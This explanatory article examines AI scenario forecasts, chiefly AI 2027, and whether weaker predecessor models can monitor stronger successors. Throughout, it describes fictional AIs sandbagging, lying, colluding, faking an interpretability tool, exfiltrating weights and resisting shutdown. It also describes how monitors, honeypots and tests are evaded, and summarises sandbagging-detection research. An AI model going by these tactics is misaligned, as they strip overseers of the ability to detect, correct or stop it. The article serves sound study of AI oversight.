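# Weaker AI models monitoring their stronger successors in scenario forecasts

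## The assumption that each AI model is watched by the one before it

An AI company that puts a new model to work needs a way to notice when the model does something the company did not intend. People can read only a small fraction of the model's output, so one option is to have another AI model read it. In several detailed forecasts of AI's near future, the company uses its previous model for this, which is weaker than the new one but more familiar. A prominent example is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in which a fictional company called OpenBrain uses a model named Agent-3 to check its stronger successor, Agent-4. Whether a weaker model can do this job depends on conditions that are easy to take for granted.

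### Scenario forecasts and *AI 2027*

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of how AI might develop, written so that its authors and others can later check it against events. *Musings on scenario forecasting and AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes writing one or two specific scenarios for the coming months and years, waiting to see what comes true, and then improving the method. Governments write scenarios too, usually for another purpose. For *AI Scenarios 2030*, the British Government Office for Science combined six major uncertainties in different ways to get five contrasting futures against which officials can test their policies. *AI 2027* follows a single path, month by month, until it forks near the end into a "race" and a "slowdown" ending. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, calls it a descriptive forecast, meaning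 that it depicts what its authors expected and not what they would recommend.

The scenario came out in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher whose shorter 2021 scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, got a good deal right. His co-authors were the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more readable. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people.

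When *AI 2027* was published, 2027 was its authors' mode, the single most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their medians, the years by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031. The group wrote it in January 2026, after several newspapers had reported 2027 as a confident prediction. The medians were later than the mode because AGI could not arrive much sooner than 2027 but might arrive decades after it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested that readers think of the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, faster than about four outcomes in five.

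Lifland said in episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026) that he and his co-authors tried to write what they thought most probable on the large questions (the dates, misalignment, government involvement). They filled in the rest knowing that any particular detail would probably turn out wrong. He put the chance of the specific goals they gave their AIs at perhaps 10% or 20%. The effort OpenBrain spends on catching a misbehaving model is one of the less certain details. In the notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland call it their best guess and add that a real company could easily do significantly more or less.

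*AI 2027* contains many numerical predictions that can be checked against events. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. The best model scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, against a predicted 85% by mid-2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo revised the overall figure in July to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%. If events follow the scenario but more slowly, Kokotajlo stretches the remaining dates to match the measured pace. At a pace of 75%, the update puts the automation of coding at the leading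 company in mid-2027, a few months later than in the scenario.

By November one measure was ahead of the scenario. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI-driven acceleration on this scale is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher, the milestone that Agent-4 represents, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is consistent with the 75% figure, which averages over benchmarks, revenue, computing power and other measures.

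The grades do not yet test the scenario's account of monitoring, since Agent-2 only starts monitoring Agent-3 in April 2027. They are still relevant to it, because the faster AI progresses, the less time a company has to get to know one model before relying on it to monitor the next.

### Generations, misalignment and scheming

The predecessor is the older, weaker model, and the successor is the newer, stronger one that follows it at the same company. The two are not always sharply distinct, because OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, and Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3 that then goes through far more training. How well monitoring works depends on the capability gap, meaning how much more able the monitored model is than its monitor at the tasks that matter for detection, such as finding a flaw that someone has hidden in code.

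Developers cannot write goals into a model directly. They train a large neural network to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks, rewarding behaviour that seems to fit a written statement of how the model should act. Afterwards they can observe what the model does, but they have no reliable way to look inside it and see which goals it has acquired. A model is misaligned if it has goals or habits other than those the developer intended.

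A model can be misaligned without being hostile. Agent-3 flatters its users, makes weak results look better and sometimes covers up evidence of failure, because its training rewarded work that looked good and could check honesty only in narrow areas. Scheming is more serious: the model knowingly works against its developer while hiding the fact. *AI 2027* calls this being "adversarially misaligned", and its story describes Agent-4 this way but not Agent-3. The distinction matters a great deal when designing a monitor, because a model with bad habits tends to leave evidence that is easy to find, whereas a scheming model chooses when to act and considers how its work will look to whoever reads it.

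### Monitoring, testing and supervising training

A monitor is an AI system that reads another system's outputs, actions or reasoning and reports what looks wrong. Once Agent-4 is doing the company's research, many copies of Agent-3 monitor it by checking every line of code and reporting suspicious activity to people. Agent-3 also has two other jobs that are easy to confuse with monitoring. During training, copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 grade Agent-4's behaviour, and the grades shape what Agent-4 becomes. Agent-3 also runs tests, including honeypots, which are staged situations that seem to give a model a chance to misbehave unseen.

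Mistakes have different consequences in each job. A grader that misses a lie during training also rewards it, and so teaches the successor which lies go undetected. Mistakes in testing are easier to correct, because researchers can erase the model's memory and run the same test again. But tests tend to be shorter and simpler than real work, and a model that can tell the difference can behave well until the test is over. Monitoring a model at work avoids this problem because the monitor sees how the model actually behaves. However, the model takes a vast number of actions with real consequences, and a monitor that raises the alarm an hour late may not prevent the harm.

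Monitoring AI systems while they work is a central tool of AI control, the branch of research on keeping these systems from doing serious harm even if they are scheming. OpenBrain's safety team works mainly on giving Agent-3 the right goals, and uses monitors in case that has failed.

### Why the predecessor gets the job

The plainest reason for this assumption is the volume of thinking to be monitored. In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, each thinking at about thirty times human speed. A chart in the scenario takes human thinking speed to be ten words a second. At that rate, the copies together think the equivalent of about 60 million words a second. Keeping up would take 15 million people, each reading four words a second without a break. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the inner circle that knows about Agent-2, two months earlier, only 25 staff for security,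 monitoring and control combined, and ten for alignment.

People also need several days to verify what Agent-3 does in one day. A company that waited for its staff to approve everything would therefore lose most of the speed for which it had built the model.

Volume and speed are reasons to use some kind of AI monitor, but the case for using the predecessor in particular rests on trust. By the time a successor exists, the company has tested the predecessor, seen it at work and fixed the faults it found. The predecessor is also weaker, so it is less able to scheme. A scheming model has to understand its own situation, work out what its overseers can see and deceive them consistently over thousands of tasks. A model that would do this badly is probably not doing it undetected, even if its goals are somewhat misaligned. The generations in *AI 2027* fit this reasoning, since Agent-2 is mostly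 aligned, Agent-3 is misaligned but doesn't scheme, and Agent-4 schemes.

The predecessor already exists, and the other candidates have obvious drawbacks. Copies of the successor could watch one another, but if the successor is scheming, its copies probably share the goals they are supposed to report. Training a dedicated monitor would take time and computing power, and the new monitor would have no track record.

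The weakness that makes a predecessor seem safe to trust also limits what it can catch. In AI 2027, OpenBrain turns to Agent-2 because its people cannot keep up with Agent-3, but Agent-2 cannot fully keep up either. The scenario says that Agent-2's help keeps the human workload manageable but worsens the intellectual disparity between supervisor and supervised.

### The assumption as an argument

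The assumption is that a company can rely on each model to expose serious misbehaviour by its successor in time for people to prevent great harm. This depends on five premises.

1. The capability gap is small enough. The monitor may be the weaker model, but it must still recognise harmful work when it reads it, including work that the successor has made to look harmless.
2. The monitor can read the successor's reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought, reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer or act. That evidence disappears if the words stop reflecting the real reasoning, or if the model reasons in what *AI 2027* calls neuralese, vectors of numbers that people cannot read.
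3. The monitor works for its overseers. It must report what it finds, and neither carelessness, a wish to please nor any leaning towards the successor may keep it quiet.
4. The monitor sees enough. Its coverage, the share of the successor's activity that it reads, has to include the places where serious misbehaviour would occur.
5. People act on its alarms. They have to tell real warnings from false alarms, which are reports of misbehaviour where there was none, and be willing to restrict or stop a model that is making them money or keeping them ahead of a rival.

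These premises depend on one another. A monitor that can read an honest chain of thought can work across a wider capability gap, because a plan stated in plain words takes little skill to spot. If it sees only the finished code, it may need to program nearly as well as the model that wrote it. Frequent false alarms make the fifth premise harder to meet, because people learn to ignore the monitor.

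The argument also has to hold at every handover. Even if Agent-2 can adequately monitor Agent-3, Agent-3 may be a poor monitor of Agent-4, because the gap between neighbouring generations may not stay the same size. The third premise also makes each handover depend on the previous one. OpenBrain's reasons for trusting Agent-3 as a monitor include what Agent-2 did and did not report about it, so a fault that Agent-2 missed in Agent-3 can weaken the monitoring of Agent-4.

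## How monitoring works and fails in AI 2027

Monitoring in *AI 2027* begins with a partial success. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 by copying its weights, the terabytes of numbers that make up the trained model. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House.

The scenario includes a technical account of how China steals the model. The thieves use an insider's credentials to reach about 25 servers and copy about 4% of the model from each, slowly enough to avoid a spike in traffic. The operation takes less than two hours. The thieves also fool or disable live monitoring, so Agent-1 probably raises the alarm too late to stop them.

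Agent-1 can do this job without understanding Agent-2, because it only needs to recognize normal traffic and the culprits are people. From April onwards, OpenBrain's monitors have a harder task because they must evaluate the work of a model more capable than they are.

### Agent-2 watches Agent-3

Several weaker AI systems, including Agent-2, read what Agent-3 produces because people can read only a small part of it. In the scenario's example, these systems would notice if Agent-3 were "obviously writing backdoors into code" that would let it escape. Nothing in the scenario suggests that Agent-2 could find a well-hidden backdoor.

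Having Agent-2 help monitor Agent-3 widens the intellectual gap between supervisor and supervised, because Agent-2 judges research less well than the best of the people it takes over from. In January it was almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but better than only about a quarter of OpenBrain's scientists at deciding which research to pursue. People now learn about Agent-3's work largely from Agent-2's reports, and Agent-2 only partly understands that work.

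The safety team can reduce this problem by erasing the memory of a copy of Agent-3, which lets Agent-2 ask the same question twice and compare the answers. For example, if an experiment involves calculations that Agent-2 cannot follow, Agent-2 can ask Agent-3 to do the experiment, wipe Agent-3's memory, and then present the same problem as an intellectual puzzle with no larger purpose. If the results differ, Agent-2 reports the discrepancy to a person. Agent-2 can also show Agent-3 the same plan twice, first as OpenBrain's and then as a competitor's, and see whether Agent-3's verdict changes. Neither check requires Agent-2 to know the right answer, but both fail if Agent-3 gives the same wrong answer each time, whether it is lying consistently or has made an honest mistake.

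After months of testing, OpenBrain still cannot tell which of three hypotheses about Agent-3 is true. The model may have absorbed the Spec, the company's written statement of how its models should behave; it may act differently once circumstances change; or it may be plotting and biding its time. Most of the staff who know about Agent-3 believe the first. In fact, Agent-3 has not absorbed the Spec, but it is not plotting either. OpenBrain most needs a monitor for a model that is scheming, so Agent-2's months of monitoring Agent-3 provide no evidence that a weaker model can catch one.

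### Agent-3 grades, tests and watches Agent-4

Agent-4 schemes to design the next model, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the Spec, while making Agent-5 appear to follow the Spec. In the meantime, it sandbags (deliberately performs below its ability) on the small share of alignment research that might correct or expose its misalignment, and on research that would lead OpenBrain to replace it. It does most of its other work as instructed, since people would notice if it stopped being useful.

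Agent-3 has a chance to prevent this during training, when it and copies of Agent-4 grade Agent-4's work and conduct, sometimes by having copies debate each other. As training goes on, Agent-3 can no longer follow Agent-4's reasoning, which is in neuralese, and Agent-4 learns exactly what looks good to Agent-3. That leaves the copies of Agent-4 to judge themselves, and no one notices that they fail. AI 2027 says in a note that a more careful arrangement might have solved the problem of who watches the watchers, but it does not describe one.

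OpenBrain then puts Agent-3 in charge of testing the finished Agent-4. Agent-3's honeypots don't work, because Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well. Researchers learn more from model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to be misaligned to see whether their methods would detect or correct the misalignment. The methods fail, which means that a scheming model would keep scheming throughout training and OpenBrain would be unable to tell. The result doesn't show whether Agent-4 itself is scheming.

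Many copies of Agent-3 check every line of Agent-4's code, but AI 2027 does not attribute any of the evidence against Agent-4 to this review. It explains this by saying that Agent-4 is much smarter than its monitors, but the type of sabotage probably matters too. A good enough reviewer could find a backdoor because the code itself is bad. If Agent-4 instead designs a weaker experiment than it could have, every line of the code may be correct, and the reviewer would have to know what a better experiment looked like to notice.

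The code review even helps Agent-4, because OpenBrain's less worried researchers argue that a misaligned Agent-4 could not do much harm while Agent-3 monitors it inside secure datacentres. But Agent-4 is now responsible for that security, so the Agent-3 monitors depend on the model they are monitoring to keep their own systems safe. Copies of Agent-4 watch the network for suspicious traffic, as Agent-1 did when it noticed the theft, and search for weaknesses that other copies then repair.

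### What exposes Agent-4

Agent-3 adds noise (small random changes) to copies of Agent-4 and finds that they perform better on some alignment tasks, but not on most other tasks. Noise should make a model worse, but the improvement would make sense if Agent-4 had been trying to do those tasks badly and the noise disrupted that effort.

The test comes from real research, which the scenario links to. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random numbers to the weights of several models, increasing the noise in small steps. They measured the ratio φ = m/b, where b is the model's score without noise and m is its best score at any noise level. For models that were answering as well as they could, φ never rose above about 1.14, a gain of 14%, while for sandbagging models it ranged from 1.18 to 10.3.

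In most of these cases the researchers had told or trained the model to underperform. The exception was Mistral Large, which had instructions to do its best on school mathematics problems but came across a developer's note indicating that a high score would prevent its deployment. It underperformed without being told to, and noise raised its score by about half. When the note instead warned against a low score, noise raised the score by less than 8%.

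The method suits a weak tester because Agent-3 can alter Agent-4's weights at random without knowing what any of them do or following Agent-4's reasoning. But Agent-3 still has to score the results. Tice and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and math problems with known answers, whereas much alignment research has no answer key. AI 2027 states in a later note that OpenBrain cannot trust Agent-3 to tell good solutions from those that merely look good. The noise test can therefore only work on alignment tasks whose results Agent-3 or a person can check, and the scenario does not specify which tasks these are.

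Agent-4 also expects the test, so it sandbags on some unrelated tasks that it thinks Agent-3 will use for comparison. If noise improved its performance on those tasks too, the improvement on alignment would look like a quirk of the method. According to the notes, Agent-4 guesses the wrong tasks, and a better guess might have hidden the pattern that gives it away.

The other evidence comes from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs of a given topic or intention. OpenBrain has trained them on many examples of bad behaviour, such as plotting against people or placing backdoors. They fire often on Agent-4, which seems to be thinking a lot about deception and AI takeover. Some of this is innocent, since alignment research requires Agent-4 to think about both, but the probes also fire when it is doing unrelated work. However, the probes are prone to false alarms,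 and OpenBrain cannot rule out that all of these signals are false.

Evidence of this kind can badly mislead investigators. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, or hid their abilities, and another team tried to work out which ones. The first team also gave models harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified only one of the five models correctly, having missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged the three models that were not sandbagging. Their probes correctly pointed to a sandbagger across many tasks, but the harmless habits triggered them too. The researchers tried adding noise only after the game, when they knew the answers. It showed some promise, but they found no strong evidence that it would have let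 the investigators win.

One method that did reveal every sandbagging model's hidden abilities in Taylor and colleagues was training the model on a single correct example of the task. But this did not settle which models were sandbagging, because some that were not also improved. OpenBrain would find the method harder to use, because the investigators took their examples from Claude Opus 4.1, which was stronger than the models they were examining, and OpenBrain has no model stronger than Agent-4. The game was harder than Agent-3's task in one respect, because a team of people was actively trying to confuse the investigators. But the hidden behaviour was a fixed one that people had trained into the models, whereas Agent-4 can plan around the tests it expects.

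AI 2027 does not claim that Agent-3 would probably succeed. Its notes call it "very plausible" that a real company would fail to catch such scheming. Agent-4 is already somewhat superhuman, especially at coding and AI research. The notes also express uncertainty about how much effort or expertise the company would devote to catching Agent-4, and about how much Agent-4 would have to misbehave to make Agent-5 serve it. In the story, Agent-4 sandbags on some tasks and lies about some of its research, but it might have needed to do very little of either, leaving less for a monitor to find.

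The evidence against Agent-4 is also inconclusive. Either finding alone could be one of the unexplained oddities common in AI work. Agent-3 reports both to the human alignment researchers, who see a pattern in the two together and circulate a memo. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the scenario's fictional Chinese company, is only two months behind. Then a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Amid the uproar, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4.

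### The race ending

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain amends the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little with a new technique. The warning signs go away, but Agent-4 is still scheming. OpenBrain has used the evidence from its tests to remove only the symptoms, so it now has less reason to suspect Agent-4 than before.

Agent-4 becomes more cautious and proceeds with designing Agent-5. Making Agent-5 serve Agent-4 involves much the same technical problems as making it follow the Spec, so Agent-4 can do most of the work openly. In AI 2027's forecast, it would probably disguise the rest, perhaps with the help of hacking. According to AI 2027, a model this capable could more likely than not break into some of the servers it runs on and control what people see there.

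The weaker AIs can still read most of Agent-4's research, understand some of it, and flag some of its lies as suspicious. When people ask Agent-4 to explain itself, it pretends the research is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing answers. The alignment team grows more suspicious and writes more urgent memos, which the company ignores along with the others.

*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds this part of the story convincing. MIRI is a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, but the review gives one author's view, not the institute's. The review predicts many alarms, all so ambiguous that people in power learn to ignore them. On this view, a better monitor might not have changed the outcome unless it could produce evidence that nobody could explain away.

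By the time OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work in November 2027, Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 monitor everything. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring, although it is three generations behind. Agent-3 is also obsolete, and Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5, which it designed. People can still read all of Agent-5's code but cannot understand it.

Agent-5 has designed much of the monitoring system it is trying to sabotage. It builds a fake interpretability tool, which supposedly shows what a model is thinking. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. The committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy and leaves the monitoring in place. By mid-2028, copies of Agents 2 to 5 are still nominally watching Agent-5, but it has completely subverted the system.

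### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, but OpenBrain doesn't shut Agent-4 down at once. It first locks the memory bank that the copies of Agent-4 had been using to share their thoughts. The half a million copies now have to message each other in English on Slack. Many of them must also invent new lies to keep up the ones Agent-4 told earlier.

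In AI 2027, OpenBrain's alignment team uses weaker models to find the stronger model's lies, because the weaker models are fast enough to read everything on Slack. The team then trains a new lie detector on those lies. OpenBrain already had lie detectors, but it had ignored them because they raised so many false alarms.

Humans carry out the decisive interrogation. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, increasing its alignment expertise fivefold. They isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 saved at weekly intervals and ask each one the same questions about its research. At first the copies all give the excuse that the work is too complicated for humans to understand. But the researchers are experts and keep asking for details. The copies cannot agree on a story, so their lies contradict one another.

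The researchers then use the lie detector to check Agent-4's earlier statements. They conclude that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read the internal workings of AI models and has kept this secret so that it could use the knowledge to make the next AI serve it. This finally persuades OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down. They bring back older models, such as Agent-3, to continue the work.

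Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, considers the language the AIs communicate in pivotal. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* he writes that humanity survives in the branch where the companies keep AI reasoning and messages in English, so that "too-dumb-to-plot" AIs such as GPT-4 can monitor them. This would explain why the weaker models become so much more useful after the vote. They can now read what the copies of Agent-4 tell each other, though they are no better at judging research than they were in September.

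It is harder to explain how OpenBrain locks the memory at all. Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity and knows that it is under suspicion. The committee could try to act before Agent-4 hears of the decision, but someone would have to plan, write and test the change on systems that Agent-4 protects. The MIRI reviewer expects an AI in this position to prepare for a shutdown by escaping from its datacentres and setting up a dead man's switch that would take effect if anyone turned the AI off. AI 2027 says in its notes that an escape would do Agent-4 more harm than good because someone would eventually notice, but acknowledges that this could be wrong. If the reviewer is right, the researchers may never get the chance to question Agent-4's copies in isolation.

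OpenBrain next trains a less capable model, Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can follow. It uses Safer-1 to develop Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned. People can no longer read the reasoning of the next model, Safer-3, but Safer-2 can. OpenBrain plans to repeat this step indefinitely, with each model overseeing the next. Its strategy now depends on predecessor monitoring, which failed to control Agent-4. The story gives some reason to expect a better result, because Safer-2 can read its successor's reasoning and has the goals OpenBrain intended, and neither was true of Agent-3.

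The plan works in the story, but OpenBrain's researchers cannot be sure of that at the time. When Safer-4 arrives in April 2028, AIs have written most of its tests and most of the argument that it is safe. If Safer-4 is misaligned, the alignment team will not find out until it is too late. AI 2027 acknowledges that the slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". The MIRI reviewer puts it more strongly, referring to "wildly optimistic miracles".

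Monitoring fails in China in the same ending. American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2, China's leading model, is probably only pretending to be aligned, and offer a set of tests designed by Safer-4. The Chinese have older models build and run the tests, which DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans ask whether DeepCent-2, which has effectively been running security in China's datacentres, might have sabotaged the tests. The Chinese are not persuaded. A month later, DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is completely misaligned.

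### Reading the work and running the tests

The events leading up to the vote suggest that a predecessor can usefully test its successor even though it is poor at judging the successor's work by reading it. Agent-3 goes over every line of Agent-4's code without reaching a conclusion, then exposes Agent-4 with a test that doesn't require understanding how Agent-4 thinks. This idea is attractive because it would mean a monitor could remain useful after its successor had surpassed it.

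In AI 2027, weaker models catch lies by reading Agent-4's research in the race ending and Slack messages in the slowdown ending. But their tests often fail. Agent-4 recognizes Agent-3's honeypots as tests, and China's older models clear a scheming model after running expertly designed tests on it.

The successful methods all rely on comparison. Agent-2 compares two answers to the same question, Agent-3 compares Agent-4's performance with and without noise, and the researchers compare isolated copies' accounts of the same research. A monitor can notice a discrepancy without being able to do the work itself. The code review is harder because Agent-3 has to judge from a single piece of work whether a much better researcher did it honestly.

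However, comparison only works if the successor cannot coordinate its answers or tamper with the results. The slowdown ending rules this out by having the shared memory locked and the frozen copies isolated. The noise test has no such protection. When Agent-3 runs it, Agent-4 controls the company's cybersecurity and already expects a test of this kind, yet its only countermeasure is to guess which other tasks Agent-3 will use for comparison. The story explains well how a weaker model could expose a stronger one, but Agent-3 succeeds only because Agent-4 guesses wrong and doesn't tamper with the test.

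## How other scenarios use, change or drop the assumption

In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 exposes Agent-4 because OpenBrain keeps its monitors running and Agent-4 does not tamper with the crucial test. Other scenarios remove one or both of these advantages. In one, the company's chief executive has monitors switched off. In another, Agent-4 gets a copy of itself out of the company before anyone finishes examining it. The AI Futures Project has written a plan for avoiding such outcomes, in which models from several companies monitor one another and none may become much more capable than the best human experts until alignment research catches up.

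### Monitors that the company switches off

In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), Alex Kastner of the AI Futures Project starts from a more hopeful premise than AI 2027. He assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they intend, but that it is harder to find out afterwards which goals an AI has. He admits that these assumptions are in tension, since a company that cannot check an AI's goals would struggle to know whether it had instilled the right ones. Together they allow for a model that does what one person wants while everyone else believes it follows the company's Spec.

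By July 2027 in this story, copies of Agent-3 run most of OpenBrain's software research, and few people look at the work. Agent-2 and Agent-3 monitors watch the development pipeline that produces each new model and report suspicious activity to the human security and alignment teams. OpenBrain set up these monitors mainly to catch spies and hackers, and secondarily misaligned AIs.

The chief executive fears that the government is about to push him aside. He has access to a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request, keeps no record of its conversations and has no monitor. He discusses with it whether it could make OpenBrain's AIs secretly loyal to him. The biggest obstacle is the company's automated monitoring and security. Agent-3 predicts that a team of its copies could do the rest if someone disabled some of the monitors, altered some logs and opened up certain databases and computing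 clusters.

In August the chief executive gathers the administrative permissions he needs. He already holds many of them, and he gets the rest from a few submissive employees under cover of a secret investigation into insider threats. Copies of Agent-3 then retrain OpenBrain's models on a corrupted dataset. When Agent-4 arrives, it appears to follow the Spec, but its real goal is to serve him.

The capability gap hardly matters in this scenario. The monitors, from Agent-3's own generation and the one before, are good enough that Agent-3 wants some of them turned off. They fail because the culprit runs the company they report to, and he could have had a smarter monitor switched off just as easily. OpenBrain would have gained more from requiring the consent of someone outside the company to suspend monitoring than from smarter monitors, since several employees went along with the request.

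Switching the monitors back on doesn't remove the loyalty, which is by then part of Agent-4's weights. Agent-4 passes it on to Agent-5 without alerting the alignment team. The government eventually creates an Oversight Committee and takes away the chief executive's special access, but he has in effect already won. Kastner reports that his team's estimates of the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming that AIs do not themselves take over.

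### A rival company's model as examiner

Kastner gives OpenBrain a commanding lead because he thinks close rivals would make it harder for one group to seize power. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a closer race. Its author wrote it in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which trains AI safety researchers, and worked on it with the AI Futures Project. The scenario keeps AI 2027's calendar. Its main changes are that OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind, and that Agent-4 does not accept being shut down.

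Early in the story, a hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update the software that its medication dispensers use. Neuro-2 removes a rarely triggered safety check to make the code faster, and four patients in intensive care die. NeuroMorph's researchers conclude from the model's logs and reasoning that it knew an overdose was possible and did not tell the engineers. Nobody had acted on the evidence in these company records before the deaths.

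NeuroMorph responds by raising the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 3% at OpenBrain, and has particular success with probes for deception. Elaris relies less on detecting deception. It trained an early version of its model, Elara-2, to be honest about its own behaviour, so the developers notice when the model's goals start to drift and can correct them before building Elara-3. The scenario's author thinks honesty can carry over from one generation to the next this way, but calls the process brittle.

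By September Agent-4 is scheming and expects that OpenBrain may find out. It is heavily involved in the company's cybersecurity, so when Chinese hackers next try to steal a model, it lets them take a full copy of its own weights and hides the traces. In early October the copy reaches DeepCent, whose model, Deep-1, is also misaligned. Deep-1 gets around DeepCent's monitoring to talk to Agent-4, and the two agree to work together.

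The real examination begins only after a whistleblower leaks the evidence against Agent-4 and the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to evaluate each other. The Department of Energy supervises, obtains both models' memories and logs, and runs several copies of each model in isolation so that they cannot collude with the rest. Over a week, the two models carry out hundreds of tests that human researchers would have needed months to devise. They decode each other's neuralese memories, set each other real tasks and look for sabotage in the results.

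Elara-3 is a contemporary of Agent-4, so the capability gap between them is much smaller than the one Agent-3 faced. But a company trusts a predecessor partly because it is too weak to scheme well, and nobody can say that of Elara-3. The officials therefore need Elara-3 examined too, and the only model able to do it is Agent-4, the one under suspicion. Agent-4 has already removed the most damning evidence from its own logs, and it uses the examination to draw attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour. Elara-3 grows more confident, correctly, that Agent-4 is scheming, but the human experts who read both sets of results find them ambiguous.

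The White House nevertheless decides that it cannot keep running an AI that is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy of Agent-4. This response is firmer than the 6–4 votes in AI 2027, and the author says that the scenario deliberately makes the American government somewhat more competent and alignment slightly easier. Even so, the decision comes weeks after Agent-4 has escaped. In China, researchers ask Deep-1 to help them interpret the American findings, and Deep-1 steers them towards doubting them.

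Agent-4 later leaks its weights onto the internet and offers its services to foreign governments, telling them that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. More than a dozen countries start using it. After an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris datacentre, the AIs negotiate. Deep-1's successor gets the rights to half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. The author thinks it is also plausible that the deal would break down and lead to world war, and chose the peaceful ending largely because it was easier to model.

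### Several monitors and a ceiling on capability

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo described how the plan deals with misaligned AIs. Under the plan, several AIs from different companies watch everything another AI does. Other teams train AIs to do suspicious things without getting caught. Each time one succeeds, the developers strengthen the monitoring and the teams try again. Over time this builds confidence that the AIs cannot get away with the kinds of misbehaviour that people have thought to test for.

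Kokotajlo believes this can work at least for AIs and tasks at about human level, where a human expert can look at a piece of work and say what the right behaviour would have been. Agent-4 was already beyond that level at AI research when Agent-3 began monitoring it. In Plan A, companies avoid the problem by pausing in the mid-2030s at "top-expert-dominating AI", which is about as capable as the best human experts but cheaper and faster. They can extend the pause for as long as alignment remains unsolved.

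The pause matters as much as the extra monitors. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes AI 2040 as putting the time between top-expert-dominating AI and superintelligence at only two months if nobody slows down. Monitors that could follow the strongest model at the start of those two months might be hopelessly outmatched by the end, however many companies had supplied them. Plan A's longer schedule also lets developers refuse profitable shortcuts such as neuralese. If neuralese were five times as efficient as reasoning in words, to use Kokotajlo's example, a company in a race would be under heavy pressure to adopt it.

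Plan A also requires companies to publish what happens in their main training datacentres, including how they train their models. This would hinder the coup in Kastner's scenario, in which a chief executive needs a few compliant employees and a period without monitoring. He would find it much harder to corrupt a training run that rival companies and foreign governments could inspect.

Kokotajlo expects the monitoring to reveal that the AIs are still misaligned, though not perfectly evil. For example, they might sometimes be dishonest. Researchers would then change the training, see how the models changed and try again. He thinks a couple of years and a huge investment could produce honest, hardworking, expert-level AIs, although nobody could prove they would stay that way in every situation. A vast number of these AIs would look for a more robust solution. In the last stage, he imagines a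 chain of trust in which people have good reason to trust the current AI, which designs a better successor, which then designs the next.

Plan A ends with something close to the older assumption that weaker models can monitor their stronger successors. Its chain of trust resembles the slowdown ending of AI 2027, where Safer-2 oversees Safer-3. But OpenBrain has months to reach that point, while Plan A allows most of a decade and uses independent monitors until then. By the time people have to rely on one generation's assessment of the next, they have much better grounds for trusting it.

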